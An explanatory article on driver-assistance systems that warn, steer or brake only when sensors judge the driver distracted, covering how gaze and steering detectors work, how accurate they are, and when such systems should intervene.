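# Driver assistance that acts only when the driver is distracted, and how it can preserve the driver's autonomy

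## What is assistance that acts only when the driver is distracted?

Distraction-triggered assistance is help with driving that a car gives, or strengthens, only while its sensors indicate that the driver is distracted. The driver steers and brakes as usual. When the driver's attention lapses, the system warns, steers or brakes, then stops or eases off once the lapse is over. Carmakers have sold simple versions since 2006, and researchers have built stronger ones in simulators and test cars.

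Suppose a driver on a rural road at 70 km/h looks down at a phone and the car begins to drift. After the driver's eyes have been off the road for 1.5 seconds, the system takes over the steering and brings the car back to the middle of the lane. It returns control once the driver has looked at the road again for 4.5 seconds. These timings come from *Adaptive automation* (2018), in which Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter built such a system in a simulator at Delft University of Technology and distracted 31 people by having them change a CD. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 29 metres before the system reacts, and nearly 90 more between the driver looking up and regaining control.

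In a car with no assistance, the drift continues until the driver notices it or the tyres leave the road. Ordinary lane-keeping assistance responds to the car's position, wherever the driver is looking. Its power over the steering is limited, and *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK Department for Transport, notes that a car may "ping-pong" within its lane if the driver gives no input. Designers cannot simply make the system act sooner. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *ADAS Lane Keeping*, early intervention feels unnatural, but late intervention lets the car veer from one lane marking to the other.

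In supervised automation, which is Level 2 on the driving automation scale published by the engineering society SAE, the machine steers and controls speed, and the human must watch it and step in when it fails. The drift would probably never start, because the machine would already be steering. A driver who glances at the phone is failing to supervise the machine. The car typically warns the driver and, if that does not work, switches off its own steering.

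Looking away can therefore have opposite effects on who controls the car. In backup automation, the human drives and the machine intervenes when the driver looks away. In supervised automation, the machine drives, but it can hand control back to a driver who looks away. Cabrall and colleagues tested that arrangement too, and concede that it "might seem odd". They point out that carmakers were already using it in 2017, and that the threat of losing the automation may discourage drivers from relying on it too much.

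### What counts as distraction

*Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* (2016) uses a common definition of distraction, in which attention moves away from activities critical for safe driving and towards a competing activity. Distraction can be visual (looking at a dashboard screen), manual (taking a hand off the wheel to dial), or cognitive (holding a conversation). Texting combines all three. Engström and Victor (2008), in *Real-Time Distraction Countermeasures*, define distraction as misallocated attention and include daydreaming, which needs no outside cause.

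Visual and mental distraction affect driving differently. Long glances away from the road slow a driver's braking and worsen lane-keeping. Mental load also slows reactions to the car ahead, but it seems to improve lane-keeping, a finding that *Is Improved Lane Keeping during Cognitive Load Caused by Increased Physical Arousal*, by Li, Markkula and colleagues, sets out to explain. *Adapting Collision Warnings to Real-Time Estimates of Driver Distraction*, by Smith, Witt and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a listening-and-speaking task delayed drivers' release of the accelerator by up to 600 milliseconds when there were clues that a conflict was coming, but made little difference when there were none. Mental distraction therefore matters more for a system that guards against rear-end crashes than for one that only keeps the car in its lane, which can mostly ignore a driver who is deep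 in conversation.

Drowsiness is a separate problem. A drowsy driver has less attention to give, whereas a distracted driver has enough and is spending it elsewhere. Donmez, Boyle and colleagues (2004), in *A Literature Review of Distraction Mitigation Strategies*, draw the line there, and the remedies differ accordingly. A typical drowsiness warning counts how often the car strays from the centre of its lane over a period and then suggests a break, commonly with a picture of a coffee cup. A distraction warning follows the driver's gaze or head and asks for attention now. (EU law set July 2026 as the date from which every new car must have one.)

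Engineers also use "distraction" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. Donmez and colleagues wrote for a research programme that counted any glance off the road as visual distraction, including a glance at a street sign.

### The parts, and what the car can do with them

Distraction-triggered assistance mostly recombines technology that cars already have. Lane-keeping assistance detects the lane markings and turns the wheel to keep the car between them. Manufacturers use the name for different systems. It can mean a brief correction near the line, a continuous gentle force that helps a driver who is still steering, or a system that does nearly all the steering, which makes it supervised automation. Forward collision warning detects an imminent crash with something ahead, often by radar, and alerts the driver, who must brake. Automatic emergency braking detects the same danger and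 applies the brakes itself.

All of these systems respond to the road, while driver monitoring estimates the driver's attention from their eyes, head, hands or driving. A system that combines the two can respond differently to the same lane drift depending on whether the driver appears to be paying attention.

At its mildest, such a system can change a warning, for example by making it louder, longer or more insistent. *Driver Distraction Injury Prevention Countermeasures*, by Regan, Victor and colleagues, describes lane warnings that come earlier for a distracted driver or stay silent for an attentive one. It also describes cruise control that quietly lengthens the gap to the car in front while the driver is distracted.

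A system can respond more strongly by giving more help with the steering. In shared steering control, the driver and the machine both apply force to the same wheel, and the driver feels the machine's share as a push. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) studies a version in which the machine's share grows as the driver's control weakens. In earlier work, the same researchers based the level of support on how hard the driver gripped the wheel.

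Some systems go further and take full control temporarily, as in the Delft simulator. The Toyota Research Institute has been developing such a system, called Guardian. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes a demonstration by John Leonard, an MIT professor who works with the institute, in which the system recognises that the driver is unaware, takes over, and later offers to return control. If nobody is fit to take control back, the system can only bring the car to a controlled stop. MIT's example is a driver who has fallen asleep, which is not strictly distraction, but any system that can take control must also be able to handle a distracted driver who never looks up.

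*Taxonomy of Mitigation Strategies for Driver Distraction* (Donmez, Boyle and Lee, 2003) describes the trade-off along this range. A mistaken intervention is more dangerous than a mistaken message, but when a crash is seconds away and the driver is not going to react, only an intervention can help.

### Why help only then?

One motive is to leave attentive drivers alone. Smith and colleagues see most crashes as the coincidence of an unexpected event and something else that spoils the driver's response to it. In the 100-car study, a US project that recorded everyday driving, the driver's eyes were off the road just before or as the trouble began in 11 of 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead. Drivers who are watching the road usually cope, and they learn nothing new from a warning. In one simulator experiment that Smith and colleagues report, attentive drivers lifted off the accelerator at about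 the same moment whether or not they got a warning.

Some evidence suggests that warnings help attentive drivers too. In a similar experiment by John Lee and others, attentive drivers collided 14% of the time without warnings and never with them. Smith and colleagues suspect that the simulator's blurry projection made the braking car hard to see. That is plausible, but fog and low sun can also make cars hard to see on real roads, so attentive drivers sometimes need help.

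Needless alerts are also a problem. In a US field test, 96 people drove cars with forward collision warning for four weeks each, 137,000 miles in all. When they reviewed their own alerts, they rated only 53% of the alerts about vehicles in their path as useful, and 14% of those about objects outside it, such as bridges. An unwanted push on the steering wheel is presumably worse than an unwanted beep. The transport researcher Steven Shladover warns in MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments* that intervening when the driver has read the situation correctly would undermine trust and could cause new kinds of accidents.

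The other motive is that people are bad at supervising machines. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota Research Institute, made this case in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017). He described how wartime radar operators became less effective as their shifts wore on. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect with a clock whose single hand occasionally jumped two seconds instead of one. The longer people watched, the more jumps they missed, even with their eyes on the clock. Supervising a car that nearly always steers correctly is much the same task. Pratt added that people may supervise even less well when failures are rarer, because their trust builds up over the uneventful miles.

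Pratt was promoting a product, but a research review by Carsten and colleagues supports his point. It concluded that Level 2 driving tends to reduce attention to the road whether or not the driver's hands stay on the wheel. With backup automation, people drive instead of supervising the car, and driving keeps them occupied. Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* quotes Toyota's Ryan Eustice doubting whether people can handle "them being the backup" and proposing a machine that works as the driver's partner.

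One argument for the partnership, also quoted in MIT Technology Review, is that if the driver and the machine each catch 99% of hazards, together they catch 99.99%, since they miss a hazard only when both fail (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Building a machine that reaches 99.99% alone is far harder. But the calculation assumes that the two fail independently and that the driver stays as careful as before. If the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the pair misses one hazard in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand. Donmez, Boyle and Lee warned in 2003 that people who expect the car to step in may take on distractions they would otherwise have avoided.

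### Three senses of the driver's autonomy

In this field, "autonomy" usually means the car's autonomy, not the driver's. The driver's autonomy covers at least three things that do not always occur together.

The simplest form of autonomy is control in the moment, meaning that the car goes where the driver steers it. Another is choosing settings in advance: how sensitive the system is, how strongly it acts, and whether it runs at all. Drivers want this choice. In the field test of collision warnings, their two most frequent suggestions were fewer nuisance alerts and a way to turn the system off in certain circumstances. Donmez, Boyle and Lee expect such adjustment to make drivers more accepting of the system, but they note that drivers would have to recognise how distracted they are, which is hard to do while distracted.

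Drivers understand a system when they can predict what it will do and tell what it is doing. This may matter more to them than designers assume. In a second US field test, drivers rated lane departure warnings more favourably than the first group had rated collision warnings, although the lane warnings came about six times as often per mile. Smith and colleagues hypothesize that this is because drivers can see the painted line that triggers a lane warning, while nothing so visible marks the point at which a collision warning should sound. Tying lane warnings to attention makes them somewhat less predictable, because crossing the same line triggers a buzz only when the system judges the driver to be distracted. Donmez and colleagues cautioned in 2004 that a system that adapts faster than the driver can follow may confuse and frustrate the driver.

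The Delft simulator shows how a design can serve one sense of autonomy and harm another. The automation disconnected the steering wheel while it steered, so the driver had no control in the moment, even for the first seconds after looking up. But a coloured bar on the dashboard made the situation very easy to understand. It was green when the machine was steering, yellow shortly before it handed back control, and red when the human was steering.

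In Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr Gill Pratt presents 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt described Guardian as "a seamless blend" of human and machine, with no on-off switch between them. Most of the time the driver feels fully in control, and the machine nudges the car back when it nears the limit of what is safe. This leaves the driver more control. But if the blend really is seamless, a driver may not know how much the car helped in a near miss, and so may not learn how close it was.

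### The first systems

Toyota built the first driver monitor to reach the market. Toyota (2005) announced a camera on the steering column that detected which way the driver's face was pointing, and connected it to the radar-based collision system the company had introduced in 2003. If a crash was likely and the driver was not facing forward, the warning came sooner. The camera went on sale in March 2006, on a Lexus sold in Japan. Toyota (2008) then added eyelid detection, so that the warning also came sooner if the driver's eyes were closed.

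Over roughly the same years, the US road safety agency NHTSA and the parts maker Delphi paid for SAVE-IT, the programme behind the 2004 review by Donmez and colleagues. NHTSA supplied about $3 million and Delphi about $2.4 million. Delphi led the work, which began in 2003, with Ford and the universities of Iowa and Michigan. Smith, Witt and Bakowski (2008) summarise the results in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 15)*. One half of the programme tried to reduce distraction, for instance by sending phone calls to voicemail when the driving was demanding. The other half adjusted collision and lane warnings according to where the driver's head was pointing. They report that this made the collision warnings more effective and both kinds of warning more acceptable. The programme left out drowsiness, though they note that a production version would have to deal with it.

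In Toyota's cars and in SAVE-IT, the driver's attention changed only the warnings. The next step was to apply the idea to steering, which the master's thesis *Shared control lane-keeping assistance with a potentially distracted human in the loop* traces to Pohl and colleagues (2007) and Blaschke and colleagues (2009). In this approach, the strength of the assistance depends on how attentive the driver is, so the driver stays in control while attentive and gets support when distracted. The thesis links this directly to the driver's autonomy, arguing that a system that always strongly restricts the driver encourages too much trust, and then more distraction.

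In *Driver distraction based lane keeping assistance*, Blaschke and colleagues linked lane-keeping support to the driver's use of the car's own screens and controls, and ran two field experiments. The first measured how typical tasks on those devices affected lane-keeping. Most tasks made the car wander more, but drivers usually stayed in their lane. The second compared different amounts of steering support. Drivers rated all of them helpful, including drivers who had kept their lane well without support.

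## How does the system tell that a driver is distracted, and how often is it wrong?

In the field experiments by Blaschke and colleagues, the car could easily detect distraction because the driver was pressing the car's own buttons. When a driver is looking at a phone in their lap or daydreaming, the system has no such record and has to infer attention from something it can measure, usually the driver's face or steering.

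### From camera image to judgement

The camera usually sits on the dashboard or near the steering wheel. In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) used an infrared camera that took 60 images a second from behind the wheel of a simulator. In each image, software finds the face, estimates the direction of the head, and then estimates the direction of gaze as a horizontal and a vertical angle.

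Some systems, such as Toyota's first monitor, track only the direction of the driver's head. Head direction is easier to measure than gaze, but a driver can look down at the speedometer while barely moving the head. In a dissertation written at Audi, *Videogestützte Überwachung der Fahreraufmerksamkeit und Adaption von Fahrerassistenzsystemen*, Trefflich (2010) investigated how closely head and gaze direction agree in typical driving, and how much head direction alone can reveal about attention.

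The software then assigns the gaze to a zone. To do this, it must first locate the road from the driver's seat, commonly by treating the driver's most frequent gaze direction as straight ahead. Algorithms differ widely in how much of the area around that point they count as the road. One that Trent Victor described in 2010 uses a circle with a radius of 10 degrees. AttenD, the algorithm in a Saab attention warning system, includes anything the driver can see through the windows within a 90-degree field. AttenD therefore classifies a driver watching a child on the pavement as attentive, while Victor's algorithm may classify the same driver as looking away.

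Every driver sometimes looks away from the road, so in the last step the software measures how long the driver looks away and flags them as distracted when the total time crosses a threshold.

### Timers and buffers

The simplest timer measures each glance away from the road. The Delft simulator worked this way, with a limit of 1.5 seconds. The count restarts whenever the driver looks up, so someone who reads a message in 1.4-second glances, with a quick look at the road between them, never reaches the limit.

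Cumulative measures close that gap. Lee, Moeckli and colleagues (2013), in *Distraction Detection and Mitigation Through Driver Feedback*, compared four gaze algorithms for NHTSA at the University of Iowa, and three of them keep a running history of glances in different ways. (Victor's algorithm, the fourth, combines a history with a single-glance timer.)

The plainest adds up all the time the eyes have been off the road in the last six seconds and flags the driver at two seconds. Another gives some extra weight to the glance in progress. It calculates a risk score

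γ = 0.2 × β₁ + 0.8 × β₂

where β₁ is the length of the current glance away and β₂ is the total time spent looking away in the last three seconds. A score above 2 counts as moderate risk. Two glances of 1.2 seconds, separated by a brief look at the road, give 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 2.16, enough to flag a driver whom a two-second single-glance timer would have missed.

AttenD uses a buffer, a rough stand-in for how much the driver still knows about the road. The buffer starts at two seconds and drains in real time while the driver looks at something irrelevant to driving, such as a phone. When the driver looks back at the road, it starts to refill after 0.1 seconds. A glance at a mirror or the speedometer starts to drain the buffer only after one second. When the buffer reaches zero, AttenD classes the driver as distracted. Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds, leaving 0.5 seconds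 in the buffer, and then looks at the road for 0.6 seconds. If the buffer refills as fast as it drains, it is now at 1.0 seconds, and a second look at the phone will empty it in one second.

Victor's algorithm flags a driver who glances away from the road for three seconds. It also flags a driver who has looked at the centre of the road for less than 60% of the last 17.3 seconds, which means looking elsewhere for about seven seconds in total.

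Many of these numbers are close to two seconds, and the main evidence for that figure comes from the 100-car study. According to Lee and colleagues, Klauer and others compared the odds of a crash for different amounts of time spent looking away from the road, and took two seconds as the point at which the increase became statistically significant. Those two seconds could be the total of several glances within six seconds, so the finding is not strictly about single two-second glances. The point at which an increase becomes significant also depends on how much data the researchers have. Two seconds is a reasonable threshold, but risk does not suddenly begin there.

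If the car ahead brakes while the driver is looking away, the driver's response can be delayed by as long as the glance lasts. According to the review in the Lee and colleagues appendices, drivers who are doing something else usually keep their glances below 1.5 seconds, though novices and people absorbed in a task look away for much longer. The same review reports that, in the 100-car study, the odds of a crash or near-crash were 8.8 times as high when drivers reached for a moving object and 3.4 times as high when they read. The odds were 1.3 times as high when drivers talked on a handheld phone, which is too close to 1 to establish an increase.

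### Inferring distraction from the driving

The other method uses steering, so it doesn't need to track the driver's eyes. A driver who looks away tends to hold the wheel still while the car drifts, then corrects more sharply on looking back. Researchers can detect these corrections by counting how often the wheel changes direction, or by calculating steering entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the steering is. On each stretch of road in the Iowa simulator, distraction raised steering entropy in at least 78% of drivers. Wandering within the lane was a weaker sign of distraction, especially in town.

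Lee and colleagues used measures like these to build classifiers that separated distracted from undistracted drives very well. But the classifiers worked on long stretches of driving, after the fact. An assistance system must decide from one second to the next, which is much harder.

Wollmer, Blaschke and colleagues (2011) worked on that harder problem in *Online Driver Distraction Detection Using Long Short-Term Memory*, with adaptive lane-keeping assistance in mind. They used a recurrent neural network, a type of model that retains earlier information, so that it could interpret a steering movement in context. It reached up to 96.6% accuracy on drivers who were not in its training data. Because it also used head tracking, this figure does not show how accurate detection would be with steering and lane position alone.

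Driving data have blind spots of their own. The signs often appear only after control has begun to slip, which leaves little time to help. They also do not identify the cause. Volvo's Driver Alert Control, on sale from 2008, compared the car's path with the path it should have taken, and a poor match could equally mean distraction, drowsiness or alcohol. A driver deep in thought may even keep the lane better than usual and so look like a good driver. And once the assistance starts to steer, the car's path partly reflects the machine's work, which makes it a poor guide to whether the driver has recovered. (Some designs get round this by making a small steering movement and measuring the driver's response.)

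Gaze gives earlier warning of a visual lapse, but it fails when the camera can't track the eyes, and it indicates little about what the driver has taken in. Combining the two sources does not always improve detection. When Lee and colleagues added steering data to Victor's algorithm, the algorithm became better at detecting one task and worse at another.

### How accurate are they?

In the Iowa comparison, 32 people drove a simulated night-time route home twice, once with distracting tasks and once without. The tasks included finding a particular arrow on a touchscreen, and reaching towards the back seat to follow a moving bug on a display with a finger. A detector scored a hit if it fired at any time during a task, and a false alarm if it fired on the same stretch of road in the undistracted drive. The results below are for each detector at its most accurate setting.

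| Detector | Touchscreen task: hits / false alarms | Reaching task: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds in six | 63% / 18% | 83% / 23% |
| Weighted glance history | 59% / 23% | 75% / 23% |
| AttenD | 86% / 40% | 99% / 38% |
| Victor's algorithm, modified | 87% / 16% | 87% / 20% |

Victor's algorithm did best overall, but it took an average of 8.1 seconds from the start of a task to give its first alert, compared with 3.9 seconds for the two-in-six rule. At 70 km/h, a car travels 157 metres in the longer time and 75 metres in the shorter. An accurate detector that relies on a long history of data may suit a report on the driver at the end of a trip, but steering assistance needs a faster one. In the urban section, the two-in-six rule slightly outperformed Victor's algorithm, which switched off at low speed.

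These results make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. The researchers tuned the detectors on the same drives they used to score them, and they replaced five participants whose eye-tracking data were poor. They also counted every period spent on a task as distraction, although some drivers may have done the task while still paying enough attention to the road.

More recent models learn directly from video. Many train on a public set of images that the insurer State Farm released through a competition. According to *PQ-DAF* (2025), the set contains 17,462 labelled images of 26 people in ten categories, including texting, drinking and talking to a passenger. *C-DIRA* (2025), which also uses these images, notes that an ordinary random split can put the same driver in both the training and the test data. A model can then score well partly by recognising the person or the car interior,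 so a high score is weak evidence that it would work for a new driver in a different car.

Accuracy is much lower on real roads than in controlled tests. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah, 2025) tested models on five-second clips from cameras in people's own cars. The models had to sort each clip into one of six categories, such as normal driving, head turned, personal grooming or stopped. The best model was right 55% of the time. An assistance system doesn't have to distinguish grooming from adjusting the radio, so some of the model's mistakes would not matter, and 55% is not its accuracy at simply deciding whether a driver is distracted.

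Distraction is hard to detect partly because a camera pointed only at the driver cannot show why the driver turned. Checking a mirror, watching a pedestrian and looking at a passenger can look much the same. Dontoh and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a view of the road ahead, stacking the two pictures one on top of the other. That raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, but lowered another's by 7.2 and the best model's by 2. The road view is probably useful, but stacking the pictures was not a reliable way to add it.

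### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Cognitive distraction is harder to detect because the driver may not look away from the road. Most attempts look for an overly concentrated gaze, since people who are thinking hard tend to stare ahead and check the mirrors and speedometer less. Victor's algorithm flags a driver whose gaze has been on the centre of the road for more than 92% of the last minute. The Iowa team lowered this threshold to 83% to give the algorithm a better chance of detecting distraction, and tested it while drivers worked through a spoken menu of flight information. It detected distraction in 73% of those periods and raised false alarms in 46% of the comparison periods. This is better than guessing, but too unreliable for a car to intervene in the steering.

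Looking more at the centre of the road is a less dependable sign of mental distraction than it once seemed. Halin and colleagues had 29 people drive a simulated motorway with and without a voice giving them sums such as 83 + 42. Over the whole drive, people looked at the centre of the road slightly less when they had sums to do (73.3% of the time, against 76.1% without), the reverse of what earlier studies found. When the researchers separated the seconds of calculation from the gaps between them, the usual pattern partly returned, with gaze narrowing during the sums and spreading out in the gaps. A detector that averages gaze over a minute would blend the two and could miss both changes.

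In the same experiment, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, produced the same signal as mental arithmetic. Drivers looked at the road centre 75.8% of the time with it on and 71.9% with it off, a larger shift than mental arithmetic caused. Both effects were small compared with the variation in the data, which had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

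Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *EyeCue*, did better by considering what the driver was looking at. Drivers often watch a red light while waiting for it to change, but a long look at a parked car on an open road may suggest distraction. Their model, which combines gaze with video of the scene, classified 74% of clips correctly, compared with 54% for gaze alone. About half the clips showed distraction, and guessing would have scored 50%. The model's accuracy fell to between 60% and 68% on a collection of videos that it had not trained on.

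The 74% figure depends on observers' judgments, since nobody asked the drivers what they were thinking. Two annotators labelled each clip by how the driver's gaze related to the scene, and an expert checked their labels. They agreed more than 98% of the time but could still have been wrong about the driver's state of mind. The model therefore learned to recognise driving that looks inattentive to an observer. For now, a car that helps only when it detects distraction will leave many preoccupied drivers without help.

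### Glasses, light and different faces

Every method that uses gaze needs to see the eyes, which sunglasses, a hand, a hat brim or a turned head can hide. Ordinary glasses can also interfere. The Iowa researchers excluded people who needed glasses and could not wear contact lenses from a second experiment, because their research-grade tracker could not follow the eyes accurately through glasses. When their version of Victor's algorithm lost the eyes, it tracked the head instead and widened the road-centre zone from 10 degrees to 20. If it lost the head as well, pressure sensors in the seat could detect a driver leaning over to reach for something. Each fallback is less precise, and the system may miss a driver in dark glasses who looks down without moving the head.

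Most gaze software is designed to work with at least part of the eyes in view. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) addresses the moments when a tracker loses the head and returns no gaze. It cites a method that, even with the eyes in view, misplaced the driver's gaze by 187 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide, roughly a tenth of its width. With an error that large, a system could confuse a glance at a mirror with a glance at the road beside it.

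Infrared cameras can work in the dark, but changing light still causes problems. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) found that researchers often do not test their detectors in low light or bad weather, and that several models perform poorly in those conditions. Accuracy can also vary from one drive to the next. In *From Laboratory to Road*, Engel and Flohr (2026) had a driver wearing gaze-tracking glasses stare at other vehicles' number plates, so they could compare the glasses' readings with a known target. The error changed between sessions, and Engel and Flohr suggest that such trackers may need to recalibrate during the drive. They tested only one person and one head-worn device, so the size of the error may differ for a dashboard camera.

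Errors also differ between groups of people. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) tested five gaze models on two large public image sets. On the first set, the average error was 9.8 to 10.7 degrees for people labelled Caucasian and 10.7 to 12.3 degrees for people labelled Afro-American. All five models were less accurate for people labelled Afro-American on the first set, and four of the five were on the second. Differences between men and women were mostly smaller. Only about 7% of the images in the first set showed people labelled Afro-American, but giving those images more weight in training did not reliably close the gap.

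These were general-purpose models and pictures, and a camera at a fixed position in a car may well be more accurate. But an average error of 10 degrees is as large as the radius of Victor's road-centre zone. If a similar gap between groups exists in cars, some drivers will get more unwanted interventions, or less help, because of how they look. Carmakers could show whether it does by publishing error rates for different groups.

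### Two kinds of mistake, about two things

The system may mistake a careful look over the shoulder for distraction and act when the driver is attentive, which is a false trigger. It may also take a blank stare at the road for attention and fail to act when the driver is distracted, which is a missed trigger.

The system can also misread the road. In a car that gives all drivers some steering help and distracted drivers more, the system can mistake a seam of tar for a lane marking and steer against an attentive driver. If a marking is worn, the system can fail to detect that a distracted driver is drifting and let the car leave the lane. If the car helps only distracted drivers, these mistakes affect fewer people, but those people are the least likely to notice a wrong push and resist it.

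Detectors can also miss a distracted driver at the end of a lapse, because most treat eyes on the road as the return of attention. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) writes about self-driving cars that sometimes hand over control, and points out that looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car recover at different speeds. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may pass the gaze test before working out what the car ahead is doing.

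False triggers can eventually make a system useless, because drivers may ignore it or switch it off. *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance* (Reinmüller, 2019) reviews evidence that people respond less to alarms that have often been wrong. In one field test of collision warnings, nearly a third of drivers would have switched the system off if they could.

### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

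Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is distracted 5% of the time, and that the detector flags 90% of distracted moments (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of attentive moments unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are distracted, and the detector flags 45 of them. The other 950 are attentive, and it flags 5% of those, about 48. Just over half of the roughly 93 flags are therefore wrong.

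In general, if *p* is the share of time the driver is distracted, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + p × s]

Specificity matters most here, because there are so many more attentive moments to get wrong.

| Specificity | Correct flags per 1,000 moments | False flags per 1,000 moments | Share of flags that are wrong |
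|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 95% | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 99% | 45 | 10 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 45 | 1 | 2% |

Improving the sensitivity barely reduces the share of flags that are wrong. If a detector caught every distracted moment but its specificity stayed at 95%, 49% of its flags would still be wrong.

Overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. A device that never flagged distraction would be 95% accurate for this driver. In the Iowa results, at its most precise setting on the touchscreen task, Victor's algorithm caught 72% of the distracted periods with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and about nine in ten of its flags were right. But half of the periods in that comparison were distracted. If only 5% had been, with the same two rates, fewer than three in ten flags would have been right.

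By this calculation, careful drivers, who need the system least, would have the most reason to think it does not work, because a larger share of their flags would be wrong. With the original detector, 18% of flags would be wrong for someone who is distracted 20% of the time, compared with 85% for someone who is distracted 1% of the time.

However, the system may intervene by mistake less often than it wrongly flags the driver as distracted. Errors come in runs, so one long look at a junction may produce many flagged moments but only one push on the wheel. A design can also wait to intervene until the car is in some danger. This prevents many mistaken interventions, because an attentive driver is seldom drifting out of the lane when wrongly flagged.

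## When should the system step in?

Even if a system could measure the driver's attention perfectly, its designer would still have to choose when it should act. If it acts early, it overrides drivers who were about to correct the car themselves, which they dislike. According to *Hybrid human-centric haptic shared control*, commercial lane-keeping systems don't consider what the driver intends, and drivers often switch them off because of the resulting conflicts. Waiting longer avoids interfering with attentive drivers, but by then a distracted driver may have left the lane or come too close to the car ahead for braking to help.

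### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the driver will not respond in time, *H* the harm to expect in that case, and *c* the cost of an intervention the driver did not need. If the system holds back, the expected harm is p × H. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because with probability 1 − p the driver would have coped alone. Acting is better when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

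act when p > c / (c + H)

The rule assumes that the intervention always works and that it costs nothing when the driver did need it.

The threshold can vary widely between situations, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a needless nudge on the wheel does 1 unit of harm by annoying the driver. If a car drifts slightly on an empty road and the driver does not respond in the next second, the harm is small, say 4 units, because there is still time to correct the drift. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the car is about to hit a stationary lorry. Needless hard braking does more harm than a nudge, say 10 units, because the car behind might run into it. But the crash would do 1,000 units of harm, so the threshold falls to 10/1,010, or about 1%.

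Suppose also that, in both situations, an attentive driver has a 2% chance of failing to respond in time and a distracted driver has a 50% chance.

| Situation | c | H | Act when p exceeds | Attentive driver (p = 2%) | Distracted driver (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drift | 1 | 4 | 20% | Leave alone | Help |
| Imminent crash | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | Help | Help |

With these numbers, the driver's attention determines whether the system should step in during a mild drift, but it doesn't affect that decision just before a crash. Distraction-triggered assistance is therefore most useful between these extremes, where the danger is real but an attentive driver would probably deal with it.

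Detector errors narrow that range. If half of all distraction flags are wrong, *p* for a flagged driver is about 26%, which is just enough to justify the nudge. If two-thirds are wrong, *p* falls to 18% and the system should not nudge.

The threshold also depends on how often the intervention works. If it works only half the time, its benefit halves, and the threshold for the mild drift rises from 20% to 33%. The harm of an unwanted nudge, *c*, is also hard to estimate. The nudge itself does little harm, but if it makes the driver switch the system off, *c* includes the loss of all the protection the system would have provided afterward.

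### Distraction, danger or both

In the Delft simulator, the automation took over steering whenever the driver was distracted, whether or not the car was drifting. This trigger is simple and acts early, but it ignores *H*. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* cites a study of everyday driving in which people spent up to 25% of their driving time on familiar tasks such as choosing a radio station. Drivers have learned to compensate for these tasks, so in many situations the tasks carry little risk. A system that responded to every one would intervene for much of the journey.

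Ordinary lane-keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking step in based on danger alone. They can therefore help whatever the reason for the driver's lapse, including daydreaming, which cameras detect poorly. But they treat all drivers as having the same *p*. The designer must pick one distance from the lane line at which the car will act, and a distance that suits a distracted driver will be too cautious for an attentive one.

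A system can be designed to act only when the driver is distracted and the car is in danger. Requiring both conditions prevents many needless interventions, but the system will fail to help if either detector misses. If one detector catches 90% of distracted moments, the other catches 95% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent, the system will respond to only about 86% of the moments when it should.

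Alternatively, the system can tolerate less danger when the driver seems distracted. It then acts early for a driver who seems distracted and late for one who seems attentive. Toyota's first driver monitor timed its warnings this way. If the camera misses a distracted driver, help still comes, though later than it should. This approach fits the threshold rule better, because under that rule distraction only raises *p* and is never a condition for help.

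### How much time is left

A system usually measures danger by estimating how long the car has before something goes wrong. One such estimate, time to line crossing, is the distance from the wheel to the lane marking divided by the car's sideways speed towards it. For small angles, the sideways speed is the car's forward speed multiplied by its angle to the lane in radians. A car travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second) and pointing one degree off course moves sideways at about 0.34 metres per second. If its wheel is 0.6 metres from the line, it will cross in 1.8 seconds.

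That formula works only while the angle stays the same. If the road bends and the driver keeps going straight, the angle grows. In a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the same car would cross the line in about 1.3 seconds, even if it started parallel to the lane. At the start, the formula would have predicted no crossing, so the system also needs to know the curve of the road ahead.

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car doing 70 km/h, 30 metres behind one doing 40 km/h, has 3.6 seconds. The formula doesn't account for braking. If both cars are doing 70 km/h, 30 metres apart, when the one in front starts to brake hard, the gap is not yet closing and the formula gives no collision time. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the car behind keeps its speed, they would collide 3.2 seconds later.

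These times also show how long the system can wait. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h. At that speed it covers 24 metres in 1.2 seconds, so automatic braking for a stationary obstacle can wait until 1.2 seconds before impact. A warning must come earlier, at 2.7 seconds before impact if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

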